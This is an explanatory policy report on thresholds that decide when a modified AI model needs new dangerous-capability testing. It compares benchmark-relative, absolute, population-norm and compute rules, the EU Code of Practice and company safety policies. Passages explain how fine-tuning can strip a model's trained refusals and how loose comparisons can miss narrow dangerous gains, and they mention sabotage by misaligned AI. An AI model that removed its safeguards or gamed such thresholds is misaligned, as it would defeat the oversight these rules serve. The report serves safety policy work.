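# Thresholds for dangerous capability gains when AI models are modified

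## What a capability threshold decides when a model is modified

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding agents is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two nodes in an artificial neural network, and together the weights determine what the model produces for a given input. Developers train the model by running the network on data and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. After the model is released, anyone who has the weights can continue adjusting them, and so can many customers who only rent access to a training service. The modified model may be better at some things and worse at others than the original.

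Most modifications are harmless, such as improving a model's summaries of scans for a hospital or teaching it a retailer's house style. A few could make a model better at designing a pathogen, breaking into computer networks or automating AI research. An ability that could materially help to cause harm on that scale is a dangerous capability. Testing for such abilities takes time and expert labour, so developers want to avoid repeating it after every small change, but skipping it after a large change would be reckless. Developers and regulators therefore need a rule for sorting the changes. A capability threshold is one such rule, which sets in advance how large a gain, or how high a level of ability, calls for new tests, stronger safeguards, a notice to a regulator or a halt.

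### Ways of modifying a model

In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of development, a network learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Changing the weights afterwards usually costs far less, and there are several ways to do it.

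Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on pairs of requests and good answers, until its own answers resemble the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of learning from example answers, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It can need very few examples; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000. Continued pretraining returns to the model's original task of predicting the next word, but on new text, such as a library of virology papers.

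There are three other ways to modify a model. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, and can be done without further training. Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. Quantisation stores each weight at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

Some of these methods can increase a model's capabilities, while others tend to reduce them. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. They expect quantisation to degrade performance in most cases. A threshold for dangerous gains is therefore most relevant to fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation and continued pretraining, though a modification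 that reduces a model's abilities may also remove a safeguard.

A model's performance can also improve without any change to its weights. A user may get better answers by asking the model to reason step by step or by including a few solved examples in the prompt. A developer may generate twenty answers and keep the best one. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use a web browser, run code and keep notes, can produce larger gains. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count any of these as changes to the model. They also exclude a chatbot's memory of its user, because it only alters the input. The boundary is less clear when a developer fine-tunes a model to use a tool and then supplies the tool.

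A threshold that applies only to modifications does not apply when somebody builds a better scaffold, even if the scaffold lets the model do much more. Comparing scores from before and after a modification is sound only if the testers use the same prompts, tools and number of attempts both times. Otherwise, some of the difference in scores comes from changes in the test.

### Capability, tendency and safeguards

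A modification can change a model's capabilities, propensities or safeguards, and a test may detect a change in one but miss changes in the others. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at a task when it tried. Its propensities are what it tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines both terms this way and gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains. Safeguards are the trained refusals, input and output filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict what users can get from a model.

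Trained refusals belong to both of the last two categories. They are tendencies that the developer builds into the weights as a safeguard, and further training can remove them. Filters and monitoring are part of the surrounding system rather than the weights, so someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can run it without either.

Each of the three can change without the others. Training on virology papers may add knowledge without changing how the model tends to behave. Training on examples of an agent that ignores its instructions may change what the model tends to do without teaching it new facts, and training it to comply with every request may remove its refusals. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a difficulty for their method, which compares capability profiles, because a model's propensities, and hence its risk, may change while its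 capabilities stay the same. They leave measuring such changes to future work.

There is some evidence that a model's ability is only weakly related to its tendency to behave safely. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models behave unsafely in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, compared each model's safety score with its rating on a popular measure of general language ability. The correlation was about 0.10, so the ability rating barely predicted safe behaviour. However, this comparison was between different models, and it does not show how fine-tuning affects a single model's tendencies.

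Capability is a good starting point for thresholds on deliberate misuse, because the malicious user supplies the intent and the model need only be able and obedient. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned. Propensity is also hard to test realistically, as the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) acknowledges in its own attempt to assess a coding model. But propensity still affects risk. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that risk arises from a sufficient level of capability together with certain propensities, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats the tendency to use a dangerous capability as part of the evidence on how likely harm is. A capability threshold therefore covers only part of the risk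 from a model that might act harmfully on its own.

### The four parts of a threshold

Anyone who writes a threshold must decide what to measure, what baseline to compare the result with, where to set the cut-off, and what happens when a model crosses it. Published thresholds often leave one or two of these vague.

One example is a biological threshold that appears, with slight variations, in the safety policies of the Frontier Model Forum's members, according to the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In paraphrase, a model crosses the threshold if it would significantly help people with little scientific training to acquire, make or use a biological weapon, beyond what other resources already allow.

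The threshold should measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it, and it has to specify the task to be testable. CSIS describes one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial of 153 participants in a laboratory found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage procedure. The same model could easily have crossed a threshold for written protocols but not one for laboratory work.

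The baseline in the specimen is "other resources", which companies interpret in different ways. Some compare the model with what was available in a fixed past year, while others use whatever is public at the time of the test. A modified model could also be compared with the original model, which can give a very different result.

The cut-off depends on the word "significantly". The Frontier Model Forum admits that the term is ambiguous and that developers must use their own judgement about how much uplift is acceptable. A number would be clearer, but no experiment can determine the right one. Pacchiardi and colleagues give formulas for the distance between an original and a modified model, but decline to propose a cut-off for any of them because they regard choosing one as mostly a policy decision.

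The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary. Company policies mostly have an if-then form, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) breaks into two steps. If a model reaches a worrying capability, the company assesses it more closely and strengthens its safeguards. The company then decides whether the model, with those safeguards in place, is safe enough to deploy or train further. In the European Union, crossing a threshold can change the modifier's legal status. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which are not legally binding, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant.

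Where a threshold is set should depend partly on what happens when a model crosses it. If the result is a week of extra testing, the threshold can be set low even if that produces many false alarms, but a threshold that halts a product needs stronger evidence behind it.

### Four types of threshold

Most proposals for modified models fall into four groups. Let *s*₀ and *s*₁ be the original and modified models' scores on the same test of dangerous capability.

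A benchmark-relative threshold is crossed when the change in score, *s*₁ − *s*₀, reaches a set amount, such as 10 percentage points. The reference is usually the original model, but it can be another model.

An absolute threshold is a fixed level, *L*. The modified model crosses it when its score, *s*₁, reaches *L*, regardless of the original model's score.

A population-norm threshold is based on the performance of a group of people or AI models. It might be the median score of trained virologists, for example, or the score of the best public model. The threshold can shift when the group's membership changes, even if nobody rewrites the rule.

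A compute threshold uses the amount of calculation that went into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a stand-in for capability, so it doesn't require testing the model. For a modification, the threshold can be an absolute number of FLOP or a share of the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission's indicative threshold is one-third of the original training compute, according to *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale.

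These names are descriptive labels that laws and company policies mostly do not use. EU guidance refers to a "significant change" in a model, and Google's policy has "Critical Capability Levels". The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds classifies them by what they measure (compute, capability, risk or outcomes). The labels here distinguish thresholds more by their baseline, because rules for modified models differ chiefly in the baseline they use. A real rule can also fit more than one label. The biological threshold above resembles a fixed level of danger but includes a comparison with other resources, and that comparison can change.

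### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company fine-tunes a model on scientific literature, using 2% as much compute as the original training. The original model scored 40% on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, and the modified model scores 52%. The median expert scores 50%, and the company's safety policy sets a fixed threshold of 60%.

| Rule | Type | Calculation | Triggered? |
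|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10 points or more | Benchmark-relative | 52 − 40 = 12 | Yes |
| Score above the median expert | Population-norm | 52 > 50 | Yes |
| Score of 60% or more | Absolute | 52 < 60 | No |
| Over one-third of original compute | Compute | 2% < 33.3% | No |

When all four rules are applied correctly to the same model on the same day, two call for action and two do not. The company could have done sixteen times as much fine-tuning and still stayed under the compute rule's line. The model is 8 points below the fixed line, so another gain of the same size would cross it.

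The results differ for a model that goes from 57% to 61%, again with 2% of the original compute. This triggers the fixed line but not the 10-point rule. The expert-median rule is ambiguous here because the model was already above the median before the modification. The rule is triggered if it applies to any modified model above the median, but not if it applies only to modifications that carry a model across it. Whoever drafts such a rule has to specify which is meant.

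Wording also matters when a rule specifies the size of a change. The rise from 40% to 52% is 12 percentage points, or a 30% increase on the original score. A rule that required "a 20% improvement" would be triggered if it meant a relative increase, but not if it meant percentage points.

The original 40% may understate what the model already knew. Suppose it refused to answer a fifth of the questions, the testers marked each refusal as wrong, and it got half of the remaining 80% right, for a score of 40%. If the refused questions were no harder than the others, the model would have scored about 50% without refusals. If fine-tuning removed the refusals and the modified model answered every question and got 52% right, only about 2 of the 12 points gained would come from new knowledge, and the other 10 would come from the loss of a safeguard.

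The fixed line and the expert median give the same results as before, since they depend only on the modified model's 52%. The result of the 10-point rule now depends on which version of the original model the testers use as the baseline. A regulator concerned with what the public can get out of the released model has reason to count all 12 points, while a developer who wants to know whether the new training data taught the model anything dangerous should count only 2.

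## Thresholds that measure change from the unmodified model

A benchmark-relative threshold isolates the effect of a modification. If a public model already contains a good deal of virology knowledge, a hospital that fine-tunes it on its discharge letters is not the source of that knowledge. Similarly, a recital of the EU's AI Act, which Pacchiardi and colleagues quote, limits the duties of someone who modifies a model to the modification itself.

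Measuring change from the original model also saves work, because the original's assessment should still hold if the modified model is no better at anything dangerous. Testers then have more time for the few modifications that increase dangerous capabilities.

A comparison can also work when nobody knows at what level a capability becomes dangerous. Anthropic (2026) describes such a case in the history of its safety policy. The company had a fixed threshold for models able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, but admitted that ruling out this level of ability was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. Showing that one model clearly outperforms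 another is easier than showing that a model falls just short of replacing an entry-level researcher.

Finally, measuring change cancels out testing errors that affect the modified and unmodified models equally, but not random error. If a test scores both models five points too high, the difference between their scores is still correct.

Thresholds that measure change from the unmodified model depend on that model having been acceptable. If its assessment missed something, every comparison with it will be wrong in the same way. The size of a change also does not show how close the model already was to a dangerous level, and a small gain from just below that level can matter more than a large gain from near zero.

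### Distance between capability profiles

Pacchiardi and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for measuring change. They wanted to know when a modified model has changed so much that the AI Act should treat it as a new one. Their preferred method starts with a capability profile, which gives the model a numerical level in each of four broad cognitive domains. Testers ask the model questions graded by difficulty and calculate each level from the share of correct answers at each grade.

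Let *C*ₒ be the original model's profile and *C*ₐ the altered model's. The study describes two main ways to turn the pair into a single distance. The L1 distance adds up the sizes of all the changes:

*d*₁ = Σᵢ |*C*ₒ,ᵢ − *C*ₐ,ᵢ|

The L∞ distance takes only the largest change:

*d*∞ = maxᵢ |*C*ₒ,ᵢ − *C*ₐ,ᵢ|

The profiles below are invented. Each has four entries, one for each domain.

| Model | Profile | L1 | L∞ |
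|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4.0, 3.5, 4.2, 3.0) | – | – |
| Modification A | (4.1, 3.6, 4.2, 4.4) | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Modification B | (4.4, 3.9, 4.6, 3.4) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Modification C | (3.9, 3.4, 4.2, 1.6) | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Modification A raises the model's score by 1.4 in one domain and barely changes the other three, while Modification B raises all four slightly. The L1 distance from the unmodified model (the sum of the absolute changes) is 1.6 for both, so no L1 cut-off can separate them. An L∞ cut-off of 1.0, which applies to the largest single change, would flag A but not B.

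Pacchiardi and colleagues nevertheless recommend L1 because it takes every capability into account and is additive. If one modification raises a single capability by 0.4 and the next raises a different one by 0.4, the L1 distances of the two steps sum to 0.8, which is also the L1 distance from the original to the final model. The L∞ distance from the original to the final model is only 0.4, the same as after the first step. L1 is additive as long as successive modifications do not push the same capability in opposite directions.

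That is a good reason to use L1 to decide whether a model is still the same model, but a weaker reason to use it to decide whether a model has become dangerous, because a person trying to misuse a model usually needs it to be very good at one thing. An L1 limit restricts single jumps only loosely. With a limit of 2.0, one capability could rise by 1.9 if the others didn't change. According to the study itself, L∞ is useful for making sure no single capability has moved too far. A regulator could set limits on both L1 and L∞.

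Both distances ignore the direction of change. Modification C reverses A's changes, so the fourth domain falls by 1.4, as might happen when a developer uses unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge, yet its distances are the same as A's. This makes sense for the study's purpose, since a model that has lost most of its abilities may no longer count as general-purpose. But a safety rule that sent C for urgent biological testing would waste time. Such a rule can count only the rises by replacing each |*C*ₒ,ᵢ − *C*ₐ,ᵢ| with the larger of zero and *C*ₐ,ᵢ − *C*ₒ,ᵢ. The sum is then still 1.6 for A and B, but zero for C.

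The choice of domains causes a bigger problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a profile will not register a modification that improves the model only on a few specific tasks. They accept this because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by how broad their abilities are. But dangerous gains can be narrow. A model could learn to troubleshoot the production of one family of viruses without scoring much higher on a broad scale of reasoning or knowledge. A profile meant to detect danger would need separate entries for hazardous biology, cyberattacks and so on, to which the same formulas could then apply.

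The authors left the choice of a cut-off to policymakers and lacked data on how many altered models each possible cut-off would classify as new. Such data would help a regulator predict its workload, but would not establish how much change is dangerous. Establishing that would require connecting distances between profiles to what people can do with the modified models. Any cut-off also has to allow for variation between runs, because an unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time.

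### Agreement on individual answers

Two models can have the same profile and still answer many questions differently. Each may get half of a test right, for example, but a different half. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure of this difference, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They were studying what happens when one language model grades or trains another. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that CAPA could also be used to compare a modified model with its original.

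CAPA uses multiple-choice questions and the probability that each model gives to each option. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions:

*c*obs = (1/|*D*|) Σₓ Σᵢ *p*₁(*o*ᵢ) × *p*₂(*o*ᵢ)

Here *D* is the set of questions, *x* is one question and *o*ᵢ is one of its options. High agreement may mean only that both models are good. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. CAPA therefore calculates the agreement to expect from unrelated models of the same quality:

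*c*exp = *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) × (1/|*D*|) Σₓ 1/(|*O*(*x*)| − 1)

In this formula, *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and |*O*(*x*)| is the number of options. The first term is the chance that both are right. The rest is the chance that they make the same mistake, if each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

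*κ*ₚ = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models of the same accuracy, and a negative score means less agreement than that. A modified model would count as new if its score fell below a chosen threshold.

Suppose the original model gets 60% of a set of four-option questions right. Fine-tuning corrects a quarter of its mistakes and leaves the rest of its answers unchanged. The modified model gets 70% right and agrees with the original on 90% of questions. If both models commit fully to one answer on each question, the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 ÷ 3, or 0.46. CAPA is then (0.90 − 0.46) ÷ 0.54, about 0.81. A modification that took a model from 70% to 60%, with the same overlap in answers, would also score 0.81, because swapping the two models does not change the result. Like L1 and L∞, CAPA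 does not distinguish improvement from damage.

Using probabilities also makes it harder to set a threshold, because an unchanged model can score 0 against itself, as an unrelated model would. If a model gives 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every question, its observed and expected agreement with itself are both 0.52, so CAPA is 0. A regulator could first score the original against itself and measure any fall from there. Alternatively, testers could use the simpler version of CAPA, which gives probability 1 to the model's chosen answer, so that two identical sets of answers score 1. This version discards information, and Pacchiardi and colleagues note that it predicted models' later behaviour less well.

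The evidence for CAPA comes from its original use. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others and found that judges favoured models similar to themselves. The average correlation between similarity and the judge's score was 0.84, and a relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. CAPA evidently measures a real similarity between models, but the experiment did not test whether CAPA can detect a dangerous change between a model and its fine-tuned version.

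CAPA may not reliably detect large gains in capability. In an example from Pacchiardi and colleagues, a modified model answers exactly as before up to a certain difficulty, then does far better on the next level. Because most answers match, the measured difference is small even though the gain in capability is large. CAPA also depends heavily on the choice of questions. The study treats this as a weakness in a general measure, but a tester who cares only about biology could use it by choosing only biology questions. Free-form answers are harder to handle because the proposed extension assumes that two models never give the same wrong answer, and nobody had tested it when the study appeared. This limits CAPA's use for tests in which a model writes a laboratory protocol or attacks a computer network.

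Profiles and CAPA both require testing the modified model. Pacchiardi and colleagues would like to predict the result from something easier to measure, such as the money, computation or data that went into the modification. They propose applying one method at a time, such as quantisation, to several models at several strengths (for example, 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit) and measuring the change in profile each time. If the strength of the modification predicted the change well, a regulator could convert a limit on profile distance into a limit on strength. Each method would need its own study, since a cheap fine-tuning technique may change a model as much as an expensive one. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not run this protocol. They also knew of no technique that would let a developer work out before release how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change its model, and they doubted that one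 would arrive soon.

### The EU test for "similarly safe or safer" models

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, contains a test of change designed with danger in mind. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired working groups behind its safety chapter. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026.

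A signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model. It judges each risk separately, so a model might qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have completed a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable and that the EU's AI Office has received. The signatory must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison. There must also be no other reasonable grounds for thinking the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

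The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, every score is no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and nothing else suggests such an increase.

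The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

The benchmark condition avoids two of L1's weaknesses because it counts only rises and applies to each score separately, so small changes on other tests cannot mask a large gain on one. If the profiles in the earlier table were benchmark scores, modification A would fail because of its fourth entry and C would pass. B would fail unless the developer could show that its four small gains were immaterial. The condition on safeguards covers fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals without teaching it anything, which no comparison of capability scores can detect.

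Passing the comparison saves a developer a good deal of work. The developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also does not have to send the AI Office an update every six months. For scale, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer still has to justify the comparison to the AI Office in its report on the model.

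The test has three weaknesses. It doesn't define "negligible", "minor" or "material" numerically. A model that was on the market before the chapter appeared can serve as a reference without ever having had the full assessment. The exemption also removes the outside evaluators who would be best placed to notice an error in a developer's comparison, which leaves the AI Office to find it by reviewing documents.

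Comparison with a reference model also suits original developers better than downstream modifiers. The code presumes that a signatory knows enough about the reference model if it built the model or has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's closed model through a rented service will rarely meet either condition. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

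### When developers test again

A developer also needs a rule for when to reopen an assessment after release. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must update their report when they have reasonable grounds to think that the case for the model's safety no longer holds, such as after a material change in its capabilities or tendencies. The change can come from further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use, so the rule covers better scaffolds as well as modifications. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Between assessments, signatories run lighter tests at times they choose, such as after a set period or amount of training.

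Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis whenever it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model covered by its published risk analyses. The risks are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI and the automation of research. For models used internally, the company publishes an analysis if a model significantly increases the risks from misalignment or automated research, and it has 30 days to do so after deciding that the model meets this condition.

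The baseline here is the best model already analysed, which need not be the one the company modified. Fine-tuning could double the abilities of a small, weak model without crossing the threshold, if the result was still less capable than that baseline. This comparison is sensible if the earlier analysis covers everything a weaker model could do, but it doesn't account for any weaker safeguards on the small model.

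The baseline has also changed. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, compared a new model only with those in the latest periodic report. Under version 3.4, from July, an analysis published alongside any earlier model also counts. Suppose a periodic report covers model X, and the company then releases Y, a much better model, with its own analysis, followed by Z, which is slightly better than Y. Under version 3.0, Z needs a new discussion because it far exceeds X. Under version 3.4 it probably does not, although several such small steps could add up to a large gain.

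Neither version attaches a number to "significantly", but an earlier one, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), gave numbers for a similar phrase. It required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. A model met this description if its effective compute had increased fourfold on automated tests in risky domains. Effective compute expresses better performance as an equivalent amount of training, so a model reached the fourfold mark if it did as well as the earlier model would have done with four times the training compute, even if part of the gain came from better algorithms. A model also met the description if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and in methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. If neither condition applied, no further testing was necessary, although a designated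 senior official could still order it.

Anthropic had no good measure of how much fine-tuning and better prompting added to a model's capability, so for these modifications even its unusually precise policy relied on a six-month trigger instead of measuring the change. A model made much more capable by fine-tuning in the first month could go without a full assessment until the sixth, and a model that had hardly changed would still get one. The policy partly made up for this by leaving headroom in the original assessment, in case someone later modified the model through the company's own fine-tuning service or stole it.

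The interval between rounds of testing was originally three months. Anthropic extended it in October 2024, after finishing one round three days late. It said the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Testing more often is not always safer, because testers may have less time to find out what a model can do.

Other developers chose different numbers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Three leading companies had picked 2, 4 and 6 for much the same quantity, which suggests that the numbers reflected how often each company thought it practical to test more than any known point at which danger begins. OpenAI's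 April 2025 revision instead covered any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that its existing safeguards did not address. That rule depends on how close the model is to a fixed level, so it can apply even after a small change.

If the company shares its data, an outside auditor can check whether a modified model has crossed a threshold stated as a multiplier. When the threshold is "significantly more capable", the auditor can only assess whether the company's judgement was reasonable.

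### Defining an enhancement in pathogen research

United States rules on pathogen research also had to specify which changes count, because almost any experiment changes a microbe in some way. In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for funding research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". The definition covered an experiment only if it enhanced a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence and the resulting pathogen was likely to be both highly virulent and capable of spreading widely and uncontrollably among people. Strains found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were. The government's broader policy of May 2024 added experiments that help a pathogen evade existing immunity, and made clear that work on a harmless strain could be covered if the result could seriously threaten public health. A year later, an executive order told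 officials to revise or replace that policy. Both definitions require an increase in danger and a minimum level of danger in the result. A rule for AI models could do the same by applying only when a modification raises a dangerous capability and the modified model also reaches a set level.

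## Thresholds at a fixed level of capability

An absolute threshold counts only the level of capability a model ends up at. The rationale is that harm depends on what a model can do, not on how it gained the ability. An attack that takes down a hospital's network does the same harm whether the attacker's model learned to find software flaws in pre-training or during a week of fine-tuning. Two models with the same dangerous abilities need the same safeguards, so one threshold can cover both new and modified models.

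A fixed threshold also catches gains that build up slowly. Suppose a developer modifies a model seven times, and each modification adds 3 points to its score on a test of hazardous knowledge, taking it from 40% to 61%. The seventh modification would cross a fixed threshold of 60%, but none would trigger a rule based on a 10-point gain over the previous version. A fixed threshold also works when nobody has assessed the original model properly, because testers measure the modified model.

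Developers can also have a reason for setting a fixed threshold at a particular level. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then set each level at the minimum capabilities a model would need to bring about that harm. A gain of 10 points can't be linked to harm in this way unless the model's starting level is known.

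### The levels that companies have set

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set thresholds at fixed levels of capability in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. Both concern severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table below paraphrases the main levels, using Anthropic's wording from July 2026 and Google's from April 2026. It omits OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, which this report discusses later, along with the model that reached it.

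| Developer | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, biology and chemistry | Give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| OpenAI | Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or use laboratory equipment to complete the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
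| OpenAI | High, cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI | High, AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical, AI self-improvement | Automate AI research fully, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
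| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Google | Cyber uplift | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
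| Google | AI research automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

Google also has critical levels for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory, and for models that have already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

Several of these levels include a comparison with a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI. A rival's release of a better model does not change either threshold, although both companies may consider rivals' models when they decide how strong the safeguards must be.

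The consequences of reaching a level also differ. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity. At the Critical level it also requires them during development, and it has committed to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that eight include conditions for halting development. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model at a critical level.

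Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections it already applies at its known-weapons level. These include classifiers that screen for dangerous uses, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and controls against theft of the weights. It also recommends an industry-wide standard that would require developers to argue convincingly that their models do not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee that it will. Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel weapons.

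### How the levels apply to modified models

In principle, a fixed threshold needs no special rule for fine-tuned variants, because testers can measure a variant like any other model. But fully testing every variant would cost too much, so developers first check whether a variant has changed enough to be worth testing.

OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model that it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from one below the High level, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. By September 2026, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI was treating even GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of its new models, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Variants of its GPT-6 models therefore no longer qualified for this exemption in those two areas. They come under the framework's general rule for new and updated models instead.

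Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities or materially better performance, and if the gain could undermine the reasons for thinking the model's risks acceptable. Staff compare each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains across several versions are counted together. The comparison draws on general benchmarks, which might not show a narrow improvement in, say, virus production. Google may also run shortened versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

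Anthropic's periodic risk reports cover all its publicly deployed models, which would include any fine-tuned version it releases. The company can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

These policies bind only the companies that wrote them, not a downstream modifier who downloads an open-weight model. However, the original developer can test likely modifications before release. OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available, and to include fine-tuning in the tests if it plans to publish the weights. Testing without refusals also resolves a difficulty in comparing scores before and after modification. Someone who later removes a model's refusals has removed a safeguard but has not moved the model closer to the capability threshold, because the original score already excluded refusals.

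### Turning a level into tests

No test directly measures "meaningful assistance" to a novice, so OpenAI starts by identifying what stops novices now. In biology, it believes one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially unwritten know-how and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It then picks automated tests of those skills and sets an "indicative threshold" for each, a score at which a model may have reached the level. Company leaders on the Safety Advisory Group consider the scores along with other evidence, such as laboratory trials with human participants, and make a recommendation to senior management.

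OpenAI used four such tests to decide whether its model GPT-6 Astra was High in biology. Astra refused many of the questions, so the company also calculated a cautious upper estimate by counting each refusal as a success.

| Test | Cut-off | Source of the cut-off | Astra's score | With refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
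| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how, 60 questions | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four cut-offs when refusals were counted as successes, but only two on the unadjusted scores. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High. Neither count determines the classification, because the framework leaves the decision to "holistic judgment", and OpenAI says laboratory trials may still change its conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum also advises developers to rely on several kinds of evidence, but admits that nobody knows which combination is enough.

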